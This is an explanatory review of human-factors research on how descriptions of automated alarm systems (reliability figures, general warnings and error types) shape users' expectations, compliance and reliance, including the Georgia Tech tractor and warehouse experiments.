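# Exact reliability figures, general warnings and error-type information: how what users are told about automation errors shapes their expectations

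## What users can be told about an imperfect automated system

Automated warning systems monitor for a particular event, such as a fire, an engine fault or another aircraft on a converging course, and raise an alarm when they detect it. They make mistakes because the evidence they work from is uncertain. An operator new to an alarm has to decide how far to believe it before seeing it succeed or fail. When it sounds, the operator can act immediately or check the raw instruments first. When it is silent, the operator can get on with other work or check the instruments anyway. Checking takes time from other tasks, but failing to check can occasionally have very serious consequences.

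At that point the operator has only an expectation to rely on. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) list marketing, product documentation, experience with related systems, and other users as sources of such expectations in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, a report on three experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Manufacturers and trainers write some of this material, so they have to decide how to word an introduction so that a new user expects about as many errors as the system will make.

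### Three forms of information

An exact figure gives the system's performance as a number, as in "correct 90% of the time". In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) told one group of participants in a simulated drone-surveillance task that a threat detector had an overall chance of success of 74% in one half of the session and 90% in the other. They kept the number on the screen throughout. A percentage can also describe only the alarms, only the silences or only the real events, and these numbers can differ widely for a single detector.

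A general description tells users about the system without giving a reliability figure. For example, Mayer and colleagues used the wording "very reliable but may make errors" in one of their introductions. Users have to guess the figure, so one person could assume 99% and another 80%.

Error-type information describes whether a system tends to give false alarms, miss real problems, or do both. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, told participants that an automated aid was "not perfectly reliable" and what kind of mistake to expect. Their description of the instructions doesn't include an error rate.

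Introductions often mix these forms. After telling participants that the system was "very reliable but may make errors", Mayer and colleagues explained both kinds of error by comparison with a smoke alarm, which may sound without a fire or stay silent during one. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) told student pilots that a traffic alert was not perfect, and that it might miss some conflicts and report others that did not exist. An experimenter who gives a general warning and a description of the errors together cannot tell afterwards which of them influenced the participants.

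### Four outcomes and two ways of using an alarm

Signal detection theory, the usual mathematical framework for describing how well a detector separates real events from noise, sorts every occasion into one of four outcomes:

- a hit, where the event is real and the system signals it
- a miss, where the event is real and the system stays silent
- a false alarm, where there is no event and the system signals one
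- a correct rejection, where there is no event and the system stays silent.

Reliability is the share of all occasions on which the system is correct:

Reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / (hits + misses + false alarms + correct rejections)

This figure counts misses and false alarms equally, so it doesn't show how many errors were of each kind. Designers control much of that split. In a collision alert, for example, they set how high the predicted danger must be before the alert sounds. A lower threshold catches more real conflicts but also flags more harmless passes. Wickens and Colcombe built two alerts that each dealt with 80 passing aircraft and were correct on 60 of them, or 75%. The alert with a neutral threshold produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms, while the one with a lower threshold produced 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers typically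 prefer the lower threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. As a result, well over half of the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting on an alarm without checking it, while reliance means neither acting nor checking while the system is silent. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a driver who changes lanes without glancing over a shoulder. The driver complies by pulling back when the car warns of a vehicle in the blind spot, and relies on the system by completing the manoeuvre when there is no warning. Dependence covers both compliance and reliance, and means overall use of the system without checking.

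Du and colleagues turned the two definitions into quantities that an experimenter can count:

Compliance = share of alarms on which the user reports a threat without checking

Reliance = share of silences on which the user neither reports a threat nor checks

Other laboratories have measured reliance and compliance less directly. Dixon and colleagues inferred them from response times, agreement with the aid and how well participants performed a second task. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, calculated how far an "alert" or "no alert" cue shifted people's readiness to report a target, compared with having no cue. Compliance scores from these different experiments are not on the same scale.

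### Three systems that are each correct 90% of the time

Suppose that a system faces 100 events, 30 of which are real (a base rate of 30%), and is correct on 90. The 10 errors may be all false alarms, all misses, or five of each.

| The 10 errors | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 30 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 30 of 40 (75%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
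| All misses | 20 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) |
| Five of each | 25 | 5 | 5 | 65 | 25 of 30 (83%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |

The last two columns give the positive and negative predictive values, which an operator needs when deciding what to do. If all the errors are false alarms, the operator can ignore the instruments while the system is silent but should remember that one alarm in four is wrong. If all the errors are misses, every alarm warrants immediate action, but there is a real event during one silence in eight. With five errors of each kind, the operator can't fully trust either state, because one alarm in six and one silence in fourteen are wrong.

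The statement "correct 90% of the time" is true of all three systems. An operator who believes it will have an accurate expectation of overall reliability but may still check at the wrong moments. The most likely mistake is probably to take 90% as the chance that any given alarm is right, when in the first system that chance is 75%. The statement "reliable but not perfect" is also true of all three systems, but it would be true of a system that is correct 80% or 99% of the time as well.

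Users who are told the error type can immediately distinguish the three systems, but they don't learn how often each one errs. The description "It gives false alarms and never misses" fits the first row of the table. It also fits a system that gives one false alarm among the 70 non-events, so that 30 of its 31 alarms are right and its overall reliability is 99%, and a system that gives 60 false alarms, so that 30 of its 90 alarms are right and its overall reliability is 40%. An operator who knows both the reliability and the error type can judge an alarm much better, though the share of alarms that are right also depends on the base rate, through Bayes' theorem.

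Dixon and colleagues had participants use one of two automated aids that made opposite kinds of error. Both aids were right on 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. One made 32 false alarms and no misses, so 40 of its 72 alarms were right, as were all 8 of its silences. The other made 32 misses and no false alarms, so all 8 of its alarms were right, but only 40 of its 72 silences were. Telling participants that the aid was "correct 60% of the time" would not have told them whether to doubt its alarms or its silences. The instruction they actually received told them which to doubt, but not how many errors to expect.

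### How to measure whether an expectation is accurate

The direct way to measure users' expectations is to ask them, before they use the system, how often they think it will be correct, and compare the answer with its true reliability. Mayer and colleagues used a questionnaire on which participants wrote down the percentage of the time they thought the system would provide correct information. The expectation error is the expected percentage minus the true percentage. If a system is correct 90% of the time, someone who expects 75% has an expectation error of −15 points, and someone who expects 97% has an error of +7. The same question asked during or after use measures perceived reliability, which is the person's estimate of how often the system has been correct and reflects what they noticed and remembered.

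Even on this measure, the average can be near zero when half of a group guesses much too high and the other half much too low, so the spread matters as well as the mean. The question also covers only overall reliability, so it won't reveal when someone has the total right but expects misses from a system that produces false alarms.

Many experiments measured trust with rating scales instead of asking people for a percentage. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as, roughly, the attitude that an agent will help a person to achieve a goal. Mayer and colleagues asked people to rate automated systems from 1 to 7 on qualities such as deceptiveness, dependability and integrity. There is no true value to compare these ratings with, so a change in rating after an introduction does not show whether the person now expects too many errors or too few. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026),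 a review of measures for the competent use of generative AI, similarly holds that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgement.

Trust ratings do not closely predict behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average "quite low". Du and colleagues gave three groups different kinds of percentage about the same detector. In the session with the less reliable version, the groups' mean trust ratings lay between 53 and 59 on a 100-point scale. But when the detector stayed silent, the group that relied on it least went without checking 38% of the time, and the group that relied on it most did so 84% of the time. Du and colleagues suggest that a single trust question may not have been sensitive enough to show a difference. They also asked participants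 how reliable they thought the detector was, but did not report the analysis because they considered it less relevant to their study. Their results therefore show that the kind of percentage changed what people did, but do not show what people came to believe about the detector.

A person who keeps checking an automated system does not necessarily expect more errors than one who doesn't, because checking also depends on what is at stake. Take the system in the table whose errors are all misses, and two operators who both know that a real event has occurred in one of every eight cases where the system stays silent. Each operator loses one point by checking. If the first operator loses 20 points for an undetected event, skipping a check loses 2.5 points on average, so that operator is better off checking. If the second loses only 4 points, the average loss is half a point, and that operator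 is better off carrying on working. They therefore behave in opposite ways even though their expectations are identical and accurate. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists task difficulty and prior experience with the automation among the other influences on dependence. Some of Du and colleagues' participants also said that they checked the detector's images because the task they were supposed to be doing was dull.

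Participants in a study by Mayer and colleagues heard one of three introductions, then steered a simulated tractor with a collision alert that was correct 90% of the time. In this small data set, what participants expected of the alert did not match how they checked it.

| Introduction | Mean expectation | Expectation error | Mean number of checks in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven, highly reliable product | 85.7% | −4.3 | 2.2 |
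| Highly reliable but may make errors, with both error types explained | 76.9% | −13.1 | 33.3 |
| Prototype | 58.6% | −31.4 | 30.6 |

The first two groups' expectations did not differ significantly, but one group checked about fifteen times as often as the other. The last two groups checked about equally often, though their expectations were 18 points apart. A reader who saw only the final column would conclude that the people who heard about the prototype and the people who heard about possible errors expected the same thing. The counts of checks come from 13 people, three of them in the middle row, because simulator faults and two exclusions removed the rest. They are more useful as a caution against inferring expectations from checking than as an estimate of how large the gap usually is.

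Reliance can also be a misleading guide to how accurate people think a cue is, because their experience with "threat" cues affects how they treat "no threat" cues. Wiczorek and colleagues compared two groups whose "no threat" cues were both right 90% of the time. In the group whose "threat" cues were right 95% of the time, participants used the "no threat" cues. In the group whose "threat" cues were right 75% of the time, the "no threat" cues had no measurable influence on what participants reported. This second group may have come to believe that the "no threat" cues were poor, or may have judged them correctly and still disregarded them. Wiczorek and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each decision, but not how accurate they thought the cues were, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

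Research on AI advice faces a version of the same problem. A user who accepts a correct suggestion may have trusted it or may have reached the same answer unaided. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how to measure such decisions, points out that a record of agreement does not show which happened.

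## What users conclude from the errors they see when told nothing

New users who are told nothing about a system still judge its reliability by watching it succeed and fail. An introduction is worth giving only if it improves on that judgment, either by making it accurate sooner or by fixing mistakes that experience doesn't correct.

A user's first few events with a system are weak evidence of its reliability. If errors fall at random and the system is correct 90% of the time, about 35% of new users will see no errors in their first ten events, while about a quarter will see two or more and could reasonably guess that it is correct 80% of the time or less. Longer experience narrows the range only slowly. Over 100 events, the same system usually makes between 7 and 13 errors, and one that is correct 85% of the time usually makes between 11 and 19, so even someone keeping a written tally could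 confuse them. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people detect an unannounced loss of 5 or 10 points of reliability, describes the errors that users must judge from as sparse and partly random.

Users also have to notice the errors. Operators tend to discover false alarms, because they check and find nothing wrong, but they may never discover a miss. Suppose two systems are each correct on 90 of 100 events, and one makes ten false alarms while the other makes ten misses. An operator who notices all the false alarms will correctly estimate the first system's reliability at 90%, but one who never discovers the misses will conclude that the second system made no errors.

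*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) examines how people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability depend on how long they have used it and how noticeable its errors are. Estimates are sensitive if people give higher figures for more reliable systems, and calibrated if the figures match the true ones. For example, estimates of 60% for a system that is 80% reliable and 70% for one that is 90% reliable are sensitive but badly calibrated.

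### Estimates that follow reliability without reaching it

Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) measured after each event what people had learned about an aid. Students at the University of Western Australia used a set of rules to classify ships on a simulated surveillance display into six types. They gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. After seeing the correct answer, they used a slider to estimate how likely the aid was to be right about the next ship. Most earlier studies had asked for such estimates only after a block of events, which hides the effect of any single error.

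In the first experiment, each participant classified 120 ships. The aid was correct on 36 of the first 40 ships (90%) for one group and 24 (60%) for the other. It was then correct on 75% of the remaining 80 ships for both groups. Nobody told the participants how reliable the aid was or that its reliability would change.

Participants initially underestimated the aid's reliability. After the change, both groups' estimates moved towards 75% but did not reach it, even though participants had by then seen the correct answer for dozens of ships. In the terms above, they were sensitive but not well calibrated. Estimates also dropped immediately after the aid made an error. This is a recency effect, in which the latest events count for more than earlier ones.

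Hutchinson and colleagues fixed the number of errors in each set of eight ships, so each error left fewer for the rest of the set. Participants were therefore lowering their estimates when the aid's next answer had become slightly more likely to be right. This recency effect would make sense if errors came in runs, for example because a sensor had failed.

The underestimates should be treated with some caution because the slider returned to 50% before every judgement, and people's answers often drift towards a starting value they see on the screen. The aid's true reliability was always above 50% in this experiment, so any such drift would have looked like underestimation. However, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites other work in which people underestimated imperfect automation, and suggests this may be because people expect machines to be flawless and so weigh each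 error heavily. If that is right, a user's estimate should be too high before the first error and fall steeply afterwards. The sharp reaction to single errors fits this explanation well, but the low early estimates fit it only if the first few errors had already lowered them.

### How an estimate changes after each event

Researchers later combined these data with data from two further experiments to work out the rule people follow when revising an estimate. In the second experiment, reliability either stayed at 75% or switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In the third, it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then recovered. The three experiments covered 240 people in eight conditions.

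The simplest rule is to keep a tally:

Estimate = (p + number correct) / (p + q + number correct + number incorrect)

Here p and q represent the user's belief before any experience, counted as p correct answers and q wrong ones already seen. With p and q both set to 1, a user who has seen 36 correct answers in 40 estimates 37/42, or 88%. One more error lowers the estimate to 37/43, or 86%. The order of the answers doesn't affect the estimate, so a user who followed this rule would show no recency effect.

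Under a different rule, called the delta rule, the user compares each outcome with the current estimate and moves part of the way towards it:

New estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an estimate of 88%, a correct answer raises the estimate to about 89%, while an error lowers it to about 79%. The fall is larger only because an error is further from what the user expected. A person can therefore react much more strongly to one failure than to one success without being prejudiced against machines.

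The best-fitting rule overall was a version with two learning rates. The user keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally answers with the slow one. When the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that something has changed, the user answers with the fast one instead. A single error can therefore cause a large but brief drop in the user's answer. For illustration, suppose both estimates start at 85%, with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.4 and a threshold of 20 points. After an error, the slow estimate is 81% and the fast one is 51%. They are 30 points apart, so the user says 51%. If the aid is right next time, the estimates become 82% and 71%, and the user says 82%.

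This two-speed rule scored best in seven of the eight conditions on a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. In the other, a different model scored best because of one unusual participant. The ordinary delta rule could not match both patterns in the data at once, because a learning rate high enough to reproduce the drop after an error made the longer-term estimates too unstable.

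Participants differed widely in ways the averages don't show. For 83% of them, one model fit clearly better than the others. Among these, one of the two versions of the delta rule was the best fit for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition, and the tally was the best fit for at most 9%. Between 9% and 37% behaved as if they held to one figure until enough evidence had built up against it, then jumped to a new one. Between 7% and 47% showed no sign of learning, which might mean only that they had stopped paying attention to the slider.

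Under the delta rule, a user's starting estimate makes up a share (1 − α)ⁿ of the current estimate after n events, where α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, that share is 60% after 10 events and 13% after 40. An introduction that changes the starting estimate should therefore have most of its effect early on, provided users find out after each event whether the system was right. The students had that feedback every time and had no other task. Operators who have several tasks, or who seldom learn whether a silence was correct, would keep their starting estimate for longer.

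People can also judge a probability differently when they learn it from events than when they read it in a statement, even if the two agree. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016) studied this gap for warnings about phishing, the use of fraudulent messages or websites to obtain personal information.

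### When the errors come and how obvious they are

Recency also affects users' estimates over a whole session. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had people steer a simulated agricultural vehicle with an imperfect collision warning. The warning made errors throughout the session for some participants, only in the first half for others, and only in the second half for others. The more recent the errors were, the less reliable people judged the system to be and the less they trusted it. Estimates collected at the end of a session will therefore depend partly on the last few minutes.

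Bad early experience can nonetheless have a lasting effect on trust. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues gave people automated recommendations for picking out the dominant colour in a display, and varied the recommendations' reliability over 300 trials. Trust declined even in a group whose automation started at 50% reliability and improved. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, participants received immediate feedback on their own performance. The automation's initial reliability affected their trust, which then fell in both groups instead of following later changes in reliability.

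Both of these experiments measured trust, whereas Hutchinson and colleagues asked for a percentage, which rose when a poor aid improved. People may recognise an improvement and still feel wary of the system, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether they do.

People judge a system more harshly for errors on easy tasks than for errors on difficult ones. Two experiments on target detection compared aids that failed on easy trials with aids that failed only on difficult ones. People who had seen errors on easy trials trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they needed it most, and performed worse overall. False alarms and misses had similar effects. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites comparable results for estimates of accuracy. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought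 a predictive model less accurate when its errors fell on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible", and Raux and Dreyfuss found much the same.

It is sensible to doubt a human colleague who fails at easy cases, because that person will probably fail at hard ones too. A machine may not find the same cases easy or hard as people do. An image detector may miss an object that any person would see and still find faint ones reliably. Users who know nothing about how the system works cannot tell when failure on easy cases is a poor guide to performance on hard ones.

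### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Meyer argued that compliance should depend only on how often alarms are right, and reliance only on how often silences are right. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance alone, and misses should reduce reliance alone.

Early experiments with simulated drones broadly supported the division between reliance and compliance. With unreliable aids, pilots handled system failures worse when the aid gave false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it missed failures. The second result is what one would expect if pilots had begun watching the instruments while the aid was silent. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where pilots looked while using a monitor that was 60% reliable and set to err towards either false alarms or misses. Their results were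 also consistent with the division.

Dixon and colleagues found a different pattern, in which misses reduced only reliance but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Participants whose aid gave false alarms became less willing to depend on its silence, even though it never missed anything. They had not learned this purely from experience, since they knew in advance which error to expect and had only eight silences in which to discover that the aid never missed anything. Other researchers, using a different task, concluded that their participants were responding simply to how often the alarm went off, not to how well the automation performed.

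Another objection, raised by Wiczorek and colleagues, is that each aid in these comparisons made only one kind of error, so either its alarms or its silences were always correct. The lopsided result might be limited to such systems, which are rare in practice. The researchers therefore built four cueing systems that made both kinds of error and tested them on 60 students, who searched blurred images for a target digit. Two of the systems were the pair mentioned earlier, which differed only in the accuracy of their "threat" cues. The other two differed only in the accuracy of their "no threat" cues, which were right 75% of the time in one system and 95% in the other. Both systems' "threat" cues were right 90% of the time.

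The asymmetry remained, as less accurate "threat" cues eliminated reliance while less accurate "no threat" cues made no measurable difference to compliance. A general loss of confidence does not easily explain this, because overall reliability differed by the same amount in both comparisons. (With targets in half of the images, the four systems work out at about 81% or 92% correct.) The loss of confidence would have to affect reliance much more readily than compliance. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on compliance.

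One suggested explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues had tried to rule this out by showing a red or green cue on every trial and telling participants after each response whether they had been right. They suggested instead that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them cautious when it gives no alarm. Participants lost ten points for every wrong answer, so the scoring gave them no reason to fear misses more, but the word "threat" may have made them do so.

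The same data give further evidence that experience leaves people undervaluing an aid. Participants would have distinguished targets from non-targets better by following the cues alone than they did by combining the cues with their own view of the image. This was true for all four systems, and was still true in the final block, after 100 trials with the cues.

More recent work gives Meyer's division firmer support. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made false alarms and misses equally noticeable to 68 participants. Trust fell by a similar amount with either kind of error. Compliance was higher with the aid that tended to miss, and reliance was higher with the aid that tended to give false alarms. The first group had learned to be careful when the aid was silent and the second when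 it gave an alarm, but this difference did not show up in their trust ratings.

The result is still compatible with some spillover, because false alarms could reduce reliance somewhat, but less than misses do. In an earlier experiment with aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable, false alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance. People seem to adjust mainly to the kind of error they meet, but also to lose some confidence in the aid overall. Experiments differ on how large that general loss is and whether false alarms cause more of it than misses do.

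In Sanchez's simulator, participants developed separate habits for responding to alarms and to silences, depending on the errors they met. Older adults adapted in the same way as younger ones but took longer. People with experience driving agricultural vehicles were less likely than others to rely on the alarms, so even users who are told nothing do not all start out equally inclined to rely on them.

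### Training that includes failures

Trainers can make sure new users see errors by building failures into practice sessions, before anything depends on the system. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared this with a verbal warning. The 24 participants supervised a simulated process control system with the help of an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

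The people who had experienced misses were less complacent about the alarms, meaning they were less inclined to leave the system unchecked while the aid was silent. They also made fewer omission errors, in which an operator fails to act because no alarm has sounded. But they did not extend this caution to the aid's diagnoses. They checked the diagnoses no more carefully and were no less likely to make commission errors, in which an operator follows a wrong recommendation.

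The experiment was small, but it compared experience directly with a statement, and experience had the stronger effect on behaviour. It also suggests that trainers would have to demonstrate each kind of failure separately, though even that may not be enough when the automation gives wrong recommendations. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias that leads people to make omission and commission errors. Bahner and colleagues' participants are a partial exception, because they made fewer omission errors.

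Exposure to failures can also make people too cautious. In an experiment with 234 participants, researchers had people critically examine an AI system's performance in a debugging exercise, hoping they would learn when to rely on it. Participants relied on the system less, but not more appropriately. The researchers suspected that seeing its weaknesses so early had discouraged people from using it.

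None of this shows that failure training gives users an accurate expectation. Someone who checks more often after training may have a better idea of the error rate or may now overestimate it. Overestimation is likely because failures are rare, so trainers usually have to include more of them than would occur naturally. If a system is correct 99% of the time, about three in five sessions of 50 practice events will contain no errors. A trainer who inserts five errors ensures that every trainee sees some, but a trainee who keeps count will conclude that the system is right 90% of the time. If the errors come near the end of the session, the recency effect will probably lower that estimate further.

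## Favourable, unfavourable and neutral descriptions: the Georgia Tech experiments

New users usually read or hear a description of a product before they see it fail. The description may cover who made the system, how thoroughly the maker tested it and how well it should perform, but it seldom includes an error rate. Mayer and colleagues studied the effect of such descriptions in three experiments, part of a project on technology acceptance for the tractor manufacturer Deere & Company. Some participants received a favourable description of a system, others an unfavourable one and, in the second and third experiments, a further group received a neutral instruction. The researchers measured only expectations in the first experiment and both expectations and use in the second and third, but for the third they published figures only for use.

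### How far a description moves expectations

The 53 students in the first experiment began by writing down how often they expected automated systems in general to perform as intended. Those who would later hear the unfavourable description gave an average of 87.18%, and those who would hear the favourable one gave 90.25%, a difference that could be due to chance. About ten minutes later, an experimenter read out a description of an automated warehouse system, and the students estimated how well it would perform, again as a percentage.

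The two descriptions were the same length and differed in four ways. Mayer and colleagues reproduce the wording from their third experiment, which also involved a warehouse system and varied the same four features.

| Feature | Favourable description | Unfavourable description |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Working on sensing technology since 1975, with products released in 1985 and 1997 | Working on sensing technology since 2000, with systems proposed in 2001 and 2004 |
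| Technology | Latest groundbreaking system | First prototype |
| Testing | Tests show that it sets the industry standard | Testing has not begun |
| Expected performance | High level, with no errors | Low level, with some errors |

Students who heard the unfavourable description now expected 71.52%, and those who heard the favourable one expected 95.17%. A short text had therefore widened the gap between the groups from 3 points to nearly 24. The last row of the table directly forecasts how well the system will work, although the researchers call the manipulation subtle. Because all four features changed together, the experiment cannot show whether the company's history would have had any effect without that forecast.

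Expectations fell by nearly 16 points with the unfavourable description and rose by 5 with the favourable one, but these changes do not show which description had the greater effect. Anyone who started at 90% could rise by at most 10 points, and the first question was about automation in general while the second was about an unfamiliar warehouse system. If students would have expected 80% after a plain account of that system, the favourable description added 15 points and the unfavourable one removed about 8. No group heard a plain account, so only the gap between the two descriptions is a secure result.

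Students agreed much less about the unfavourable description. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary around their average, was about 20 points in that group and 4 in the other. Answers of 55% and 90% would both have been unremarkable after the unfavourable description. Readers who see "some errors" have to supply the number themselves.

The students' starting figure, about 89% across the two groups, is relevant to the common claim that people expect automation to perform perfectly. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality*, calls this expectation the "perfect automation schema" and says it makes automation's errors especially memorable. Mayer and colleagues consider 89% consistent with earlier evidence that people think automation rarely errs, but taken literally it means one failure in nine, which is far from perfect.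 About two in five of the students were thinking of a particular system when they answered, such as a cash machine, a car's navigation system or a desktop computer. Errors in these systems are often harmless, so the figure may be a poor guide to what people expect from an alarm they have never used.

Nobody can say which description gave students the more accurate expectation, because they never used the warehouse system and it had no true reliability to compare their answers with.

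### Why the favourable description came closest

In the second experiment, participants used the tractor simulator, whose collision alert was correct 90% of the time. They used the arrow keys to keep a drifting square inside a box. They could hold down the space bar to check for obstacles, but could not control the square while doing so.

All three groups expected the alert to make more errors than it did. It was right in 90% of events, but average expected reliability was about 86% after the favourable description, 77% after the neutral instruction and 59% after the unfavourable description. The favourable description had presented the alert as a proven and highly reliable product.

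The favourable description led to a small expectation error because the alert was good. Participants gave their estimates before they had any experience of the alert, so they would have given the same estimates for a worse one. The table shows what their expectation errors would have been in that case.

| True reliability | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the actual alert) | −4.3 | −13.1 | −31.4 |
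| 80% | +5.7 | −3.1 | −21.4 |
| 70% | +15.7 | +6.9 | −11.4 |
| 60% | +25.7 | +16.9 | −1.4 |

Given these averages, the favourable description brings users' expectations closest to the system's actual reliability if the system is correct more than about 81% of the time. The neutral instruction does so between about 68% and 81%, and the unfavourable description does so below about 68%. A manufacturer would have to know the system's reliability to choose between them, and could then simply state it instead.

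Similar descriptions also produced different average answers in the two experiments. Favourable descriptions produced averages of 95% for the warehouse system and 86% for the collision alert, while unfavourable ones produced 72% and 59%. The texts were not identical and the systems did different jobs, so either difference could explain the change. As before, answers varied most after the unfavourable description, with a standard deviation of 21 points, compared with 9 for the favourable description and 13 for the neutral instruction.

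### The neutral instruction

Mayer and colleagues' neutral instruction combined the warning that a system is "very reliable but may make errors" with the smoke-alarm explanation of false alarms and misses. They modelled it on the introductions that participants in automation experiments often receive. If it changes how people use a system, similar introductions may have done the same in many other studies.

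In the tractor experiment, people who heard the neutral instruction had expectations near those of the favourable group but checked the alert about as often as the unfavourable group. The researchers had thought the neutral group would expect more errors, because only that group had learned what kinds of error the alert could make.

The neutral group heard that the alert was highly reliable, while the unfavourable group heard that it was a prototype. The neutral group's average expectation was 9 points below the favourable group's. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with only about 22 people divided among three groups could easily miss a real difference of this size. The neutral instruction may well have lowered expectations somewhat.

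To explain the checking, Mayer and colleagues suggest that people who understood the two kinds of error were better at recognising and remembering them, and so came to underestimate the alert's reliability. They draw on research into how expectations direct attention. Cantor and Mischel, for example, told people that they would learn about extraverts or introverts, then had them read statements about a person. Those expecting an extravert were more confident that they had seen extravert traits that were not in the statements.

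A simpler explanation is that the definitions gave people a reason to check. Someone who has just learned that an alert can fail to sound when there is an obstacle may look at the field more often to catch one, without changing their estimate of the alert's reliability. The researchers do not report how reliable participants thought the alerts were during or after use, which we would need to know to decide between these explanations.

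The behavioural result is also fragile, since only three of the 13 people in the analysis came from the neutral group. Seven others were left out because the simulator failed, and all seven were using the version that gave false alarms. The researchers excluded two more because they checked far more often than anyone else, and one of these had heard the favourable description. The five people remaining in the favourable group made 11 checks, an average of 2.2. If the person excluded from that group made 100 checks, including them would raise the average to 18.5.

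The experiment offers some evidence that an introduction still matters after the first failure. Dependence on the alert fell after each of its errors and then recovered, and the differences between the groups lasted the whole 30 minutes.

### Eighty minutes in a simulated warehouse

In the third experiment, which was larger and longer, sixty younger adults (average age 20.5) and sixty older adults (average age 70.7) managed a simulated warehouse for about 80 minutes. They matched the barcodes of incoming packages against a list while an automated system monitored trucks being loaded and signalled when each one was full. They could look inside a truck at any time, but had to stop matching packages to do so. The session had four blocks of 40 trucks each. In the first three blocks, the system was correct 90% of the time, and its errors were either all false alarms (signalling before a truck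 was full) or all misses (failing to signal a full one).

Twenty younger and 20 older adults received each description. Participants then estimated how often the system would be correct. Mayer and colleagues say the neutral group's expectations were equivalent to the favourable group's but give no percentages, so the size of the expectation errors in this experiment is unknown.

In the first block, younger adults depended on the system for 58.00% of events after the favourable description, 40.50% after the unfavourable one and 35.25% after the neutral instruction. The first figure was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The tractor experiment had shown the same pattern with far fewer participants.

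Older adults depended on the system more overall, and the descriptions affected them differently. Those who heard the favourable description depended on it only 5 points more than those who heard the unfavourable one, which could easily be chance. Both groups depended on it more than the neutral group did, the favourable group by 21 points. The report's discussion concludes that older adults showed no significant effect of expectations, although its own analysis of this block found one.

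After the questionnaire about expectations and before the first block, all participants also practised with a system that made no errors. Younger participants practised on five trucks and older participants on seven. This practice could itself have changed what they expected. Chappell (1997), whose work Mayer and colleagues review, found that people who had used a perfect version of a system the day before were less likely to detect the first failures of a version that was 90% reliable.

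### What faded after the first block

By the second block, the descriptions no longer had a statistically significant effect on compliance or reliance in either age group. The researchers conclude that the influence of an introduction may not last beyond 20 to 30 minutes. That roughly fits the delta rule, under which a user's starting estimate can have little influence after 40 events. However, under the same rule the groups should gradually converge during those 40 events, whereas younger adults' dependence stayed fairly level throughout the first block.

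The averages show a less clear pattern than the significance tests. Among younger adults, compliance in the first block was about 16 points higher after the favourable description than after the unfavourable one, according to the report's comparison tests. The gap was still 15.5 points in the second block (62.13% against 46.63%) and 10.5 in the third. The neutral group's compliance moved closer to the favourable group's, from 21 points below it in the first block to 7.5 points below in the second and less than 4 points below in the third. With 20 people in each group and large differences between individuals, a gap of 15 points can be significant in one block and not in the next without having changed. The experiment therefore does not establish that the difference between the favourable and unfavourable descriptions disappeared after 20 minutes.

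The kind of error participants encountered increasingly affected whether they acted on alarms. In the fourth block, the system's reliability dropped to 60% without warning.

| Block | Younger adults, false alarms | Younger adults, misses | Older adults, false alarms | Older adults, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.2% | 68.3% | 63.3% | 86.8% |
| 2 | 39.2% | 69.8% | 56.4% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 35.0% | 71.5% | 50.1% | 88.7% |
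| 4 (60% reliable) | 33.9% | 78.6% | 54.8% | 93.0% |

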